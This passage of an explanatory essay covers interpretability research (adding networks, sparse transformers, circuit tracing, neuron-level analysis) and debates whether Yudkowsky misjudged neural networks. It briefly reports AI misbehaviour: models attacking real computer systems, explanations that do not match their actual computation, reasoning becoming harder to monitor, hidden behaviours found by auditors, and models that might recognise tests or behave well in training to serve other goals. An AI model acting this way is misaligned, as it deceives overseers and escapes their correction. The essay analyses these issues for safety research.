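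The network represents each rotation by the cosine and sine of its angle. To combine two rotations it uses an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

With the angles for 70 and 60, this is

(−0.468) × (−0.914) − (−0.884) × 0.405 ≈ 0.786

which is the cosine for mark 12. A similar identity gives the sine. The last part of the network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its mark and the pointer. An answer right under the pointer scores 1, and one on the far side of the dial scores about −1.

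With a single dial, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. The number 25, for example, belongs at mark 11, next to the mark for 17, so it scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five dials, whose pointers move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit, and adds their scores.

| Marks per unit | Score of 17 (correct) | Score of 18 | Score of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
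| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Only the correct answer is under the pointer on all five dials. (The real network gives some dials more weight than others.)

A pattern found in a network can easily have nothing to do with how the network gets its answers, so Nanda and colleagues tested their account by changing parts of the calculation. The network's middle layer has 512 neurons, units that each add up their weighted inputs and pass on a single number, called an activation. The activations of 433 of these neurons closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one dial. When the researchers replaced these activations with the formula's values, the error rose by only 3% and the network got no more answers wrong. Removing any one of the five dials from the output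 made the error much larger. Removing everything except the five dials reduced the error by 70%, so what their account left out was apparently mostly noise.

The account also explained why the network improved suddenly during training. After about 1,400 passes through the training examples, the network had memorised them, but it did badly on questions it had not seen for thousands more passes before the jump. Anyone who tested only its answers would have thought that nothing was happening in between. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do if it used only the five dials, and found that this score had started to improve long before the jump. The network was building its dials all that time, but it did well on new questions only once training had also cleared away the memorised answers. Even so, the researchers could not predict when the jump would come.

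The task helped the researchers, because they knew what addition was and could recognise the trigonometry when they saw it. The analysis still took a lot of work by hand, and the result doesn't cover every network that learns to add. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that other researchers found networks that use a different method, called "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" method above, and networks that use more than one method at once. The same paper tested whether a network would be easier to read if each weight could take only two or three values. The network learned much the same algorithm as before, so restricting the weights didn't make it much easier to read.

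### Turning small networks into code

Eric Michaud and colleagues automated this kind of work for another sort of network in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Their system trains small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a few numbers as memory. It finds the smallest one it can that does the task, then transforms the memory so that its values fall on whole numbers. This lets it list the new memory that follows from each combination of old memory and input. Finally, it searches for a short formula that reproduces the list and writes that formula as Python.

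One task was to add two binary numbers. The resulting Python code keeps a carry bit and applies the same two rules to each column as a processor does. Gradient descent found these rules from examples, and a second program made them readable. People can therefore sometimes learn what addition is from a network that adds, even though training a network was one of the hopeless plans in Yudkowsky's addition parable.

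The system solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30. The method is clever because gradient descent does most of the searching, which is the main difficulty of program synthesis. But it works only if the network learns something like a short program. All 62 tasks were exact manipulations of numbers or symbols, and a network that recognises cats may contain no program short enough to extract.

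### Networks with most of their connections missing

Another approach is to change the training so that the resulting network is readable. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every neuron draws on everything in the layer below. Gao's team kept only the largest weights after each training step and set the rest to zero, so each neuron had few connections. The resulting networks resemble Charlie Steiner's best guess in 2018 at what MIRI's transparent alternative might look like, though they still learn by gradient descent.

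To see whether this helped, the researchers gave the networks simple tasks and removed as much of each network as they could without spoiling its performance. The part that remains is the circuit for the task. The circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks with a similar overall error. The circuits were also necessary, since the network did far worse at the task when the researchers removed only its circuit.

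In one task, the network had to end a piece of text in Python code with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes the two kinds. The network then uses attention, which lets a transformer fetch information from earlier positions, to find the opening mark and copy its type to the end. A person can check each step in a few minutes.

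*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such networks can be explained individually, far more than in dense networks. The zero weights need no explanation, so this covers a large part of the network.

Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability. They also found it hard to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while Kimi K2 has a trillion weights. Making sparse networks larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, so the method might come to need less computation, but no company would train a leading model this way at present. The researchers also tried training a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with connections that translate between the two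 at each layer. The results were preliminary, but if this works on a large scale, people could read the sparse network to understand what the dense one is doing.

### Following a language model to its answer

Single neurons in dense language models seemed a poor place to start, because the same neuron often responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. In 2023 researchers began training a second network to convert the language model's activations into a much longer list of "features", each meant to stand for one concept.

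In *Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Anthropic's researchers used features to trace how a model gets from a question to an answer. They trained a more readable component to imitate the model's neurons, then built a replacement model that uses this component in place of the neurons. For a particular prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, and which influenced the answer.

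A companion paper in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, applied this method to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

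The model's method for adding 36 and 59 was stranger. One group of features estimated the total, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but didn't match the method shown in the graph.

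The researchers got satisfying insight from tracing about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper's examples come from those successes. A graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to understand. The replacement model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time, so the researchers had to add correction terms that nobody could interpret. The graphs also took the model's attention as given, so they could show that information had moved from one word to another, but not why the model had attended to the word it came from.

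Features turned out to be less tidy than they first appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes how different teams got different lists of features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text unrelated to religion. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, features generally did no better than simpler methods. Some common measures of quality also fail to distinguish features a model has learned from those found in a network with random weights. By 2025 many researchers had stopped hoping for a single technique that would explain everything.

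### The argument for single neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. He had helped produce some of the evidence against them. A well-known neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he and others took this as a sign that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata now thinks they misinterpreted the neuron. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he points out that cats' faces and car fronts both have a pointed, V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce its activation.

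Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures come from neurons that first detect one thing and then extend to related things. A neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find the combination baffling. He also blames old designs. When he retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements, keeping its size and training pictures the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where he had previously found almost none.

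He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. These figures are for half-neurons, because he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included, and he calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

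His earlier project, at OpenAI in 2023, had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 figure came from a different model, GPT-2 XL, and a different test. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The test still differs from the 2023 one, but the model is the same, so newer models can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%.

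Claims like these are easier to trust if a description of a neuron can predict what it does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe each neuron they studied in another Qwen model. A second model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off.

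Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero each time the model ran raised its error by only 2.9%. This makes the model much easier to study, because a researcher can concentrate on a small part of its activity for any one word. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions, including one that mostly relates to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes.

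Other groups had been moving in the same direction. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons could be as compact as circuits made of features, without needing a second network to translate the model first. One circuit of about a hundred neurons could control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

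In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model makes "John" a more likely answer both to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and to one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. This shared effect explains why the neuron is active for two questions that otherwise seem unrelated. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

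So the parts of a language model are a good deal more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. The result falls somewhere between Steinhardt and Amodei's optimism in 2013 and Yudkowsky's expectation of gibberish. (Steinhardt has since worked on the problem himself, as an author of both the adding-network paper and the one by Arora and colleagues.)

### From readable parts to predictable behaviour

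Neel Nanda, who led the work on the adding network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was not persuaded that the neuron findings change the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thought that Cammarata's standard for saying a neuron has one meaning was too loose and that several of the examples still looked like mixtures. Hindustan Times reports a more basic worry that a neuron that detects pointed objects could become part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. Knowing what each neuron does separately would not reveal this.

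The example is silly, but the arithmetic supports his point. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which makes about 47 billion pairs, and a combination that matters may involve hundreds of neurons. Most combinations surely do nothing interesting. But Nanda's team could explain how the neurons in the adding network worked together to produce the answer, and a correct description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL would not explain how they work together.

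Understanding the parts of a system is also different from being able to guarantee its behaviour. With the adding network, someone who knew nothing about dials could try all 12,769 questions and be certain of every answer. A language model accepts far too many prompts for that, so a developer can only test a sample. If a model passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

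3 / n

To show that a model does something terrible less than once in a million uses, the developer needs about three million tests with no failures. A popular model may handle that many requests in a few hours. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test or if somebody is deliberately looking for a prompt that makes it misbehave. Understanding the model ought to help here, because knowing the mechanism behind a behaviour can help predict what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tried.

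Understanding parts of a large trained network has so far been useful in modest ways. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by reading what they do, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for finding out how further training had changed a model. They helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in test models. Shone and Dunlap also used them to find that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who checked only the model's answers could easily miss this.

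Several researchers who once hoped to reverse-engineer language models completely have moved to this kind of work. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced such a change in 2025, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's team did the same. For years the Anthropic team mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research that could make AI safer immediately or within about 18 months, along with some basic science.

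Lindsey gives practical reasons for this. Anthropic's models have done things they should not have, such as attacking real computer systems, and somebody has to find out why. Developers have also relied on reading the notes a model writes for itself before it answers, but this written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team wants to be able to monitor activations directly before the written reasoning stops being useful.

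None of this contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that intelligence can be understood in principle. But the researchers best placed to attempt a complete explanation have put other work first, and AI companies release their models without waiting for one.

### What assurance now rests on

Developers can't prove that a model is safe by inspecting its internals, so they argue for its safety from several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is one example. According to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

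METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of that part of the report on 20 October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the review as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low. There are three main ways to argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe: it isn't capable of it, somebody would catch it in time, or it has no tendency to try. METR agreed mostly because the models' capabilities are limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims.

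METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each better model, whatever the model's aims. An argument based on good aims would not weaken in this way, but it is the one for which a developer most needs to know what is going on inside the model. Even a million tests in which a model behaves well can't easily distinguish successful training from a lack of circumstances that would give the model a reason to behave badly. Interpretability research may eventually make it possible to tell the difference, and the auditing results are a small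 step in that direction, but METR did not treat understanding of the models' inner workings as a reason for confidence.

Few AI researchers had expected this to be solved quickly. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Only about 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical state-of-the-art system's choices, meaning a correct and understandable explanation of its internal decision-making.

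That is a stricter test than whether a specialist can explain a neuron, since it concerns ordinary users and particular decisions. Circuit tracing gave specialists at Anthropic a satisfying explanation for about one prompt in four, after much work. Users mostly have to ask the model, and when the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation was wrong.

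## Whether the early writing was a forecast, and what the miss implies

Yudkowsky's posts of 2007 and 2008 gave no probability that neural networks would succeed and no date by which anyone could call them a failure. In a 2016 reply to Yudkowsky on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan similarly complained that Yudkowsky's later writing described very rapid gains in AI's abilities as possible without giving a probability or a time frame. Readers have to work out what Yudkowsky was predicting before they can judge how badly he missed, and they disagree about what he was predicting.

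### Three readings of the same writing

On the harshest reading, he thought opaque networks would not reach intelligence. In a 2007 post he mocked people outside AI who kept offering neural networks as the revolutionary new idea, writing that the idea had been around for three decades and there was "still no general intelligence". In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, which MinibearRex (2012) dates to 17 November 2008, he wrote that networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years ("connectionist" is an older word for AI built from neural networks). He also told a commenter, "I'm no fan of neurons". In another post he imagined somebody building a network as parallel and complicated as a brain and waiting for intelligence to emerge, and wrote, "And nothing happens. Why should it?"

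The same posts also support a milder reading, that he was attacking a bad argument for networks and took no position on the networks themselves. Right after the remark about 30 years of failure, he added that this fact alone didn't justify any particular conclusion. He wrote that not every old idea is bad, but that people should stop selling this one as new. He objected to the comparison with brains on logical grounds, since two things that share one property need not share another. He also described with approval a robot that ran on a network of about twenty neurons. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the builders knew how the whole thing worked.

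The most favourable reading of Yudkowsky is that he thought opaque networks might well work and that this would be bad news. The best evidence is his book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). In it he called neural networks opaque, doubted that anyone could easily make them less so, and wrote that the people who developed them had not been thinking about long-term safety. He wanted "Friendly AI", his name for AI whose builders have deliberately given it good aims. His "nightmare scenario" was a world where mature, powerful, public techniques combine to make an unfriendly AI, but researchers would have to redo three decades of work to build a friendly one.

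The chapter also gives a general rule that the better the hardware, the less people need to understand to build AI. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with an enormous amount of computation and no understanding. Yudkowsky's joke version, Moore's Law of Mad Science, is that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

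The draft is dated August 2006, so Yudkowsky (2006) wrote all this before the mocking posts. He also described one way opaque AI could be built, in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without anyone deeply understanding the combined system, and believe without good reason that it will be friendly. He therefore did not think opaque AI was impossible.

But the chapter doesn't show that he expected networks to succeed. He compared early hopes for networks trained by backpropagation to alchemy. He called the idea that large computers would make AI possible "an extremely questionable assumption", and he doubted that a thousand times more hardware would produce anything like a thousand times more intelligence.

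The three readings are compatible. A person can believe that networks probably won't work any time soon, that the usual argument for them is bad, and that their success would be a disaster. It seems most likely that Yudkowsky believed all three.

### The arguments on LessWrong

In 2022 and 2023, users of the forum LessWrong disputed these passages at length. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that neural networks had done extremely well and that Yudkowsky had been wrong about them in the 2007 post, not merely unlucky in his timing.

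Another user replied that "neural networks", as people used the term in 2007, didn't specify the systems that later succeeded. Most of the difficulty in building AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was in finding the right kind of network and paying for enough computing power to train it. An enthusiast who said only "use neural networks" had solved neither problem. The same user warned against reading too much into "I'm no fan of neurons", a remark Yudkowsky had made to a commenter defending a well-known book about the limits of early networks.

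Turner proposed asking, for each passage, how likely a person who expected networks to work would have been to write it, and how likely a sceptic would have been. If a sceptic would have been ten times as likely, a reader who began with even odds should end at ten to one that Yudkowsky was a sceptic. It would be a mistake to multiply again for every passage, as Graham's spam filter does for every word, because Yudkowsky was largely repeating himself. Even so, a single factor of ten is strong evidence, and it is hard to read the passages together and put the figure much lower.

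The two ended up closer in their views than they began. Turner's opponent accepted that the posts were evidence against Yudkowsky's taste in research, at least about what would work, though not necessarily about what people could make safe. Turner agreed that in a mature world people would take their time and understand intelligence before building it.

Zack M. Davis, a programmer and regular contributor, defended the milder reading elsewhere on the site. He pointed to the dialogue in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, where a character praises neural networks for solving problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that not knowing how your AI works is bad, though he could have replied that the networks don't solve the problems. This is a good observation, but the objection to the post is older than the success of language models. When MinibearRex reposted it for discussion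 in December 2012, the only commenter wrote that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that people didn't understand and that outperformed other methods. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was entitled to his preferences about research but was stating them as certainties.

Gwern Branwen, a writer known for arguing early that bigger networks would keep getting better, gave the most complete defence of Yudkowsky. Branwen wrote that Yudkowsky had never denied that networks could work, and that his main objection was always that nobody could see inside them. Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, but so did Branwen and nearly everyone else. In 2008 even the most enthusiastic laboratories had achieved little more than winning a contest to read handwritten digits. Branwen's one exception was Shane Legg, who expected deep learning to reach human level in the mid-2020s. Legg based this partly on growing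 computing power and partly on new discoveries about the brain, though Branwen noted that DeepMind later abandoned most of the research those discoveries inspired.

That account understates the error, though it fairly describes how things looked in 2008. The hope that people would understand AI before they built it was about timing. Someone who thinks opaque networks are thirty years off can reasonably spend those years on theory. MIRI made roughly that choice, and was still looking for a replacement for gradient descent when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

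### Could he have known and kept quiet?

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders suggested that if he had seen the potential of neural networks, he would have kept it to himself. He thought they were dangerous, and praising them would have attracted more people to them. On this view, his silence is no evidence of what he privately expected.

Turner answered that Yudkowsky hadn't been silent. A person guarding a dangerous secret can avoid the subject, but Yudkowsky repeatedly brought the idea up and disparaged it, which was dishonest if he secretly believed in it. He could also have registered the prediction without revealing it by publishing a hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can practically recover the text from the hash, but if the forecaster publishes the text years later, anyone can check that the two match.

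Turner also invoked a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Under the rule, a person's present confidence that he had unusual foresight about AI must equal the average of the confidence levels they might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. If learning that he had published a sealed prediction that came true would raise their confidence, then learning that he hadn't must lower it.

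How much the lack of a sealed prediction lowers the probability that someone had foresight depends on how many people with foresight seal their predictions. Suppose that probability starts at 50%, and that 20% of people with foresight would have published a sealed prediction, against 2% of people without it. Then seeing one would raise the probability to 91%, but not seeing one would lower it only to 45%. So Turner was right about the direction, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against anyone. His opponent preferred a scoring rule that penalizes wrong predictions but not the absence of predictions. Under that rule, Yudkowsky avoids a penalty only if his posts were not predictions, which was the original dispute.

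Yudkowsky's own words in 2021 are stronger evidence against the idea that he secretly made a correct forecast. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, published as Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he admitted to holding back ideas about how to reach AGI, saying that if such a theory is true, it is a disservice to Earth to speak it. But he said his specific ideas were not "just scaling up Stack More Layers", meaning bigger networks of the same sort. So he was withholding a different route from the one the companies then followed with so much success.

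### What he said later

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. In 2013 he still thought that neural networks had lost. One LessWrong user remembers him writing on Facebook, sometime between 2014 and 2017, that deep learning had changed his view somewhat but that he still didn't think networks were the royal road to AGI. This is only a recollection, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

AlphaGo affected his views more. In January 2016, when DeepMind announced that the program had beaten a professional player, he wrote that this was a sign that little time was left, unlike Deep Blue or self-driving cars. The next year he admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He blamed this on having been too moderate. He had argued in his debate with Hanson that AI could improve very suddenly, and he thought AI progress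 had turned out to be even more sudden than he had argued.

By 2021 he had drawn a second lesson from the Go programs. He used to think that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein was tiny on any sensible scale of intelligence, so an AI would cross it almost at once. He told Ngo that the gap must be a little wider than he had thought, because the programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional strength to beating the world's best players.

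Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3 was evidence against his views. Yudkowsky granted that it was "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. But it did not convince him that developers could reach human-level performance just by scaling the design up to 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. Ngo also asked whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky could not think of any, and said he usually could not know such things from his model of the future.

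Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether GPT-3 understood anything. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to imagine its remixed sentences becoming more coherent until a later version could debate an economics professor competently. Yudkowsky thought that could happen without the program being able to do any science. It would be like a person with a very good memory who had read the same argument on the Internet the day before.

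In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which developed arguments that weren't already on the Internet. This doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky, because he had doubted only that scaling alone would be enough, and companies also used reinforcement learning. But this additional training didn't require the understanding of intelligence that he had once thought indispensable.

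In a December 2021 essay, he predicted that the methods would change. He wrote that three decades were enough for some big paradigm shifts, so anyone forecasting AGI for 2050 should not assume that people would build it with the networks of 2021. He allowed that the technology might still be very similar if the world ended in 2025. He also doubted that the next little trend would be "mixture of experts", the design that Kimi K2 and many other large models now use.

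By 2023 he had stopped expecting a rival approach to arrive first. In a TED talk he described AI systems as giant, inscrutable matrices of numbers that people nudge towards better performance until the systems inexplicably start working. His wild guess was that AI smarter than humanity would come after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". One chapter of the 2025 book he wrote with Soares is called "Grown, Not Crafted". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sums up the book's thesis as the claim that life on Earth ends if OpenAI and other companies succeed in building the AI they are trying to build right now. The danger he described in 2006 as one path among several had become his main forecast.

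### Should the miss count against his other claims?

Turner thinks the miss should count against what Yudkowsky now says about danger, because he sees the same kind of argument there. In his conversation with Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky said that nothing done with gradient descent on a giant network will produce something like a human being with 7.5 megabytes of evolved brain wiring and a childhood. Turner argues that Yudkowsky is now saying networks are too unlike brains to end up with humanlike values, just as he said in 2008 that they were too unlike brains for us to expect intelligence from them just because brains have it. The 2008 argument failed because artificial networks and brains turned out to share something important, and Turner suspects that the new one will fail in the same way.

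How far one bad miss should lower anyone's trust depends on how many good judges made the same mistake. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that Yudkowsky is a reliable judge of AI, and that an unreliable judge would have missed the rise of networks 90% of the time. If Branwen is right that almost everyone missed it, a reliable judge might have done so 60% of the time. The reader's 70% then falls to

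(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 61%

If a reliable judge would have missed it only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives 34%. A miss rate that low would have been a lot to expect of anyone in 2008. It becomes a more reasonable expectation with each year after 2012, and Yudkowsky was still sceptical for several of those years.

Training might also produce intelligence more easily than good values, for a reason Yudkowsky gave in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of dangers that Zvi Mowshowitz called definitive in *On AGI Ruin*. A system with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so training on almost any task pushes it towards true beliefs. Nothing comparable pushes it towards caring about people, because a system with other goals can predict the world just as well and can behave well in training to serve those goals.

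This argument doesn't rely on a comparison with brains, so Turner's point doesn't apply to it. Its own weakness is that companies do train their models to behave well, after first training them on human writing that is full of human values. Whether that training changes a model's aims or only its behaviour is an open question, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how little anyone can yet prove about it. What Yudkowsky expected of neural networks in 2008 is not much help in answering this question, because it is about current networks.

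Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, went through Yudkowsky's arguments one at a time in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) and put the chance of doom at around 5%. One of those arguments compares AI training with evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people invented contraception, so Yudkowsky warns that a system can come out of training with aims quite different from those it was selected for. Pope objected that evolution could adjust only the genome, which sets up a brain that then learns over a lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network itself at every step. He thought a person's upbringing was a closer comparison.

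Yudkowsky's own rule from 2008, that two things sharing one property need not share another, counts against him here. Evolution and gradient descent both improve a design without understanding it, but they may differ in other ways. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the 2025 book relies on vague theory illustrated by lengthy parables and analogies. Contraception proves that a process of this general sort can produce a mind whose aims differ from what the process optimized for. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether developers can prevent it.

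Yudkowsky's defenders draw the opposite conclusion from the critics. They say he feared AI that nobody understands and hoped it would be too hard to build. It turned out to be easier than he hoped, so they argue that the world is in more danger than he thought. The nightmare scenario was in print in 2008, so this reply wasn't invented after the fact. But it will persuade only people who already accept that opaque AI is likely to be deadly, which Pope and Turner dispute. It also assumes that the change from clean AI to trained networks made every danger worse, when some dangers became smaller.

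### Which arguments needed a clean design

In 2012, the philosopher Colin Allen wrote that the risks may be rather different if AI comes from explicit, top-down reasoning than if it comes from implicit, bottom-up processes. He was replying to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version of Yudkowsky's chapter, and his reply was printed with it. He wished Yudkowsky had looked at how engineers were trying to build AI. He added that if the advice was to avoid relying on backpropagation, it was hardly news, but within a few years the field had come to rely on it.

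Yudkowsky's proposed solution needed a clean design more than anything else did. He wanted an AI that could rewrite itself many times and keep exactly the same aims. His model was the way engineers check a computer chip with 155 million transistors. People guide a program through a formal proof, and a simpler program verifies each step. An AI might do the same for every change to its own code. That works only if somebody can write the aims down as a statement to prove, and nobody can locate the aims in a trained network. AI can now write enormous proofs, as Claude did for the 123 software libraries, but the statement of the aims is still missing. Yudkowsky closed the chapter by asking people to create AI as "the exact application of an exact art", but the companies have since built AI without such an art.

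His expectation of a sudden leap in ability also leaned on a clean design, though less heavily. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to k more, then the total from one initial improvement is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

With k at 0.9994, this adds up to about 1,667 improvements and then stops. With k at 1.0006, it never stops, and the size of a round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. This sensitivity to k applies to any kind of AI, but the speed depends on how long a round takes. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that reads its own source code and rewrites it from scratch. A large network can't usefully read its own weights, so it has to help people design and train a successor, which takes months and many chips. The runaway remains possible, but it would probably start more slowly than he imagined.

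He thought governments could do little to prevent any of this. They can control nuclear weapons by controlling plutonium, he wrote, but computers are everywhere, even in wristwatches, and people lack only the knowledge to build dangerous AI. This is much less true of systems that take thousands of specialised chips to train than of a compact program that could run on anything, because governments can count the chips. Yudkowsky and Soares's book now proposes an international ban on large unmonitored collections of them. By his own standards, the arrival of big, expensive networks is good news for government control, unless Byrnes is right that something smaller will replace them.

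Other arguments in the chapter did not depend on a clean design. One is that being able to do something is different from wanting to, so nobody should assume that a clever AI will be kind or cruel. Another is that an AI with indifferent aims could still be deadly, because people are made of atoms that it could use for something else. A third is that the range of possible minds is vast, and two AIs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Pope objects to the third argument on the grounds that developers don't pick minds at random from the whole range. They train similar networks on much the same human writing, which ought to make the resulting AIs more alike and more like us. The objection is reasonable, but it applies only because Yudkowsky was wrong about which kind of AI would come first.

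One of Yudkowsky's arguments was about trained networks from the start. He told a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but the army found that it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky worried that an AI trained to make people smile might make a similar mistake, and that nobody would find out until it was powerful enough to fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. This problem would hardly have come up if people had built AI the way he wanted, but they didn't, so it is now one of the main things that safety researchers test for.
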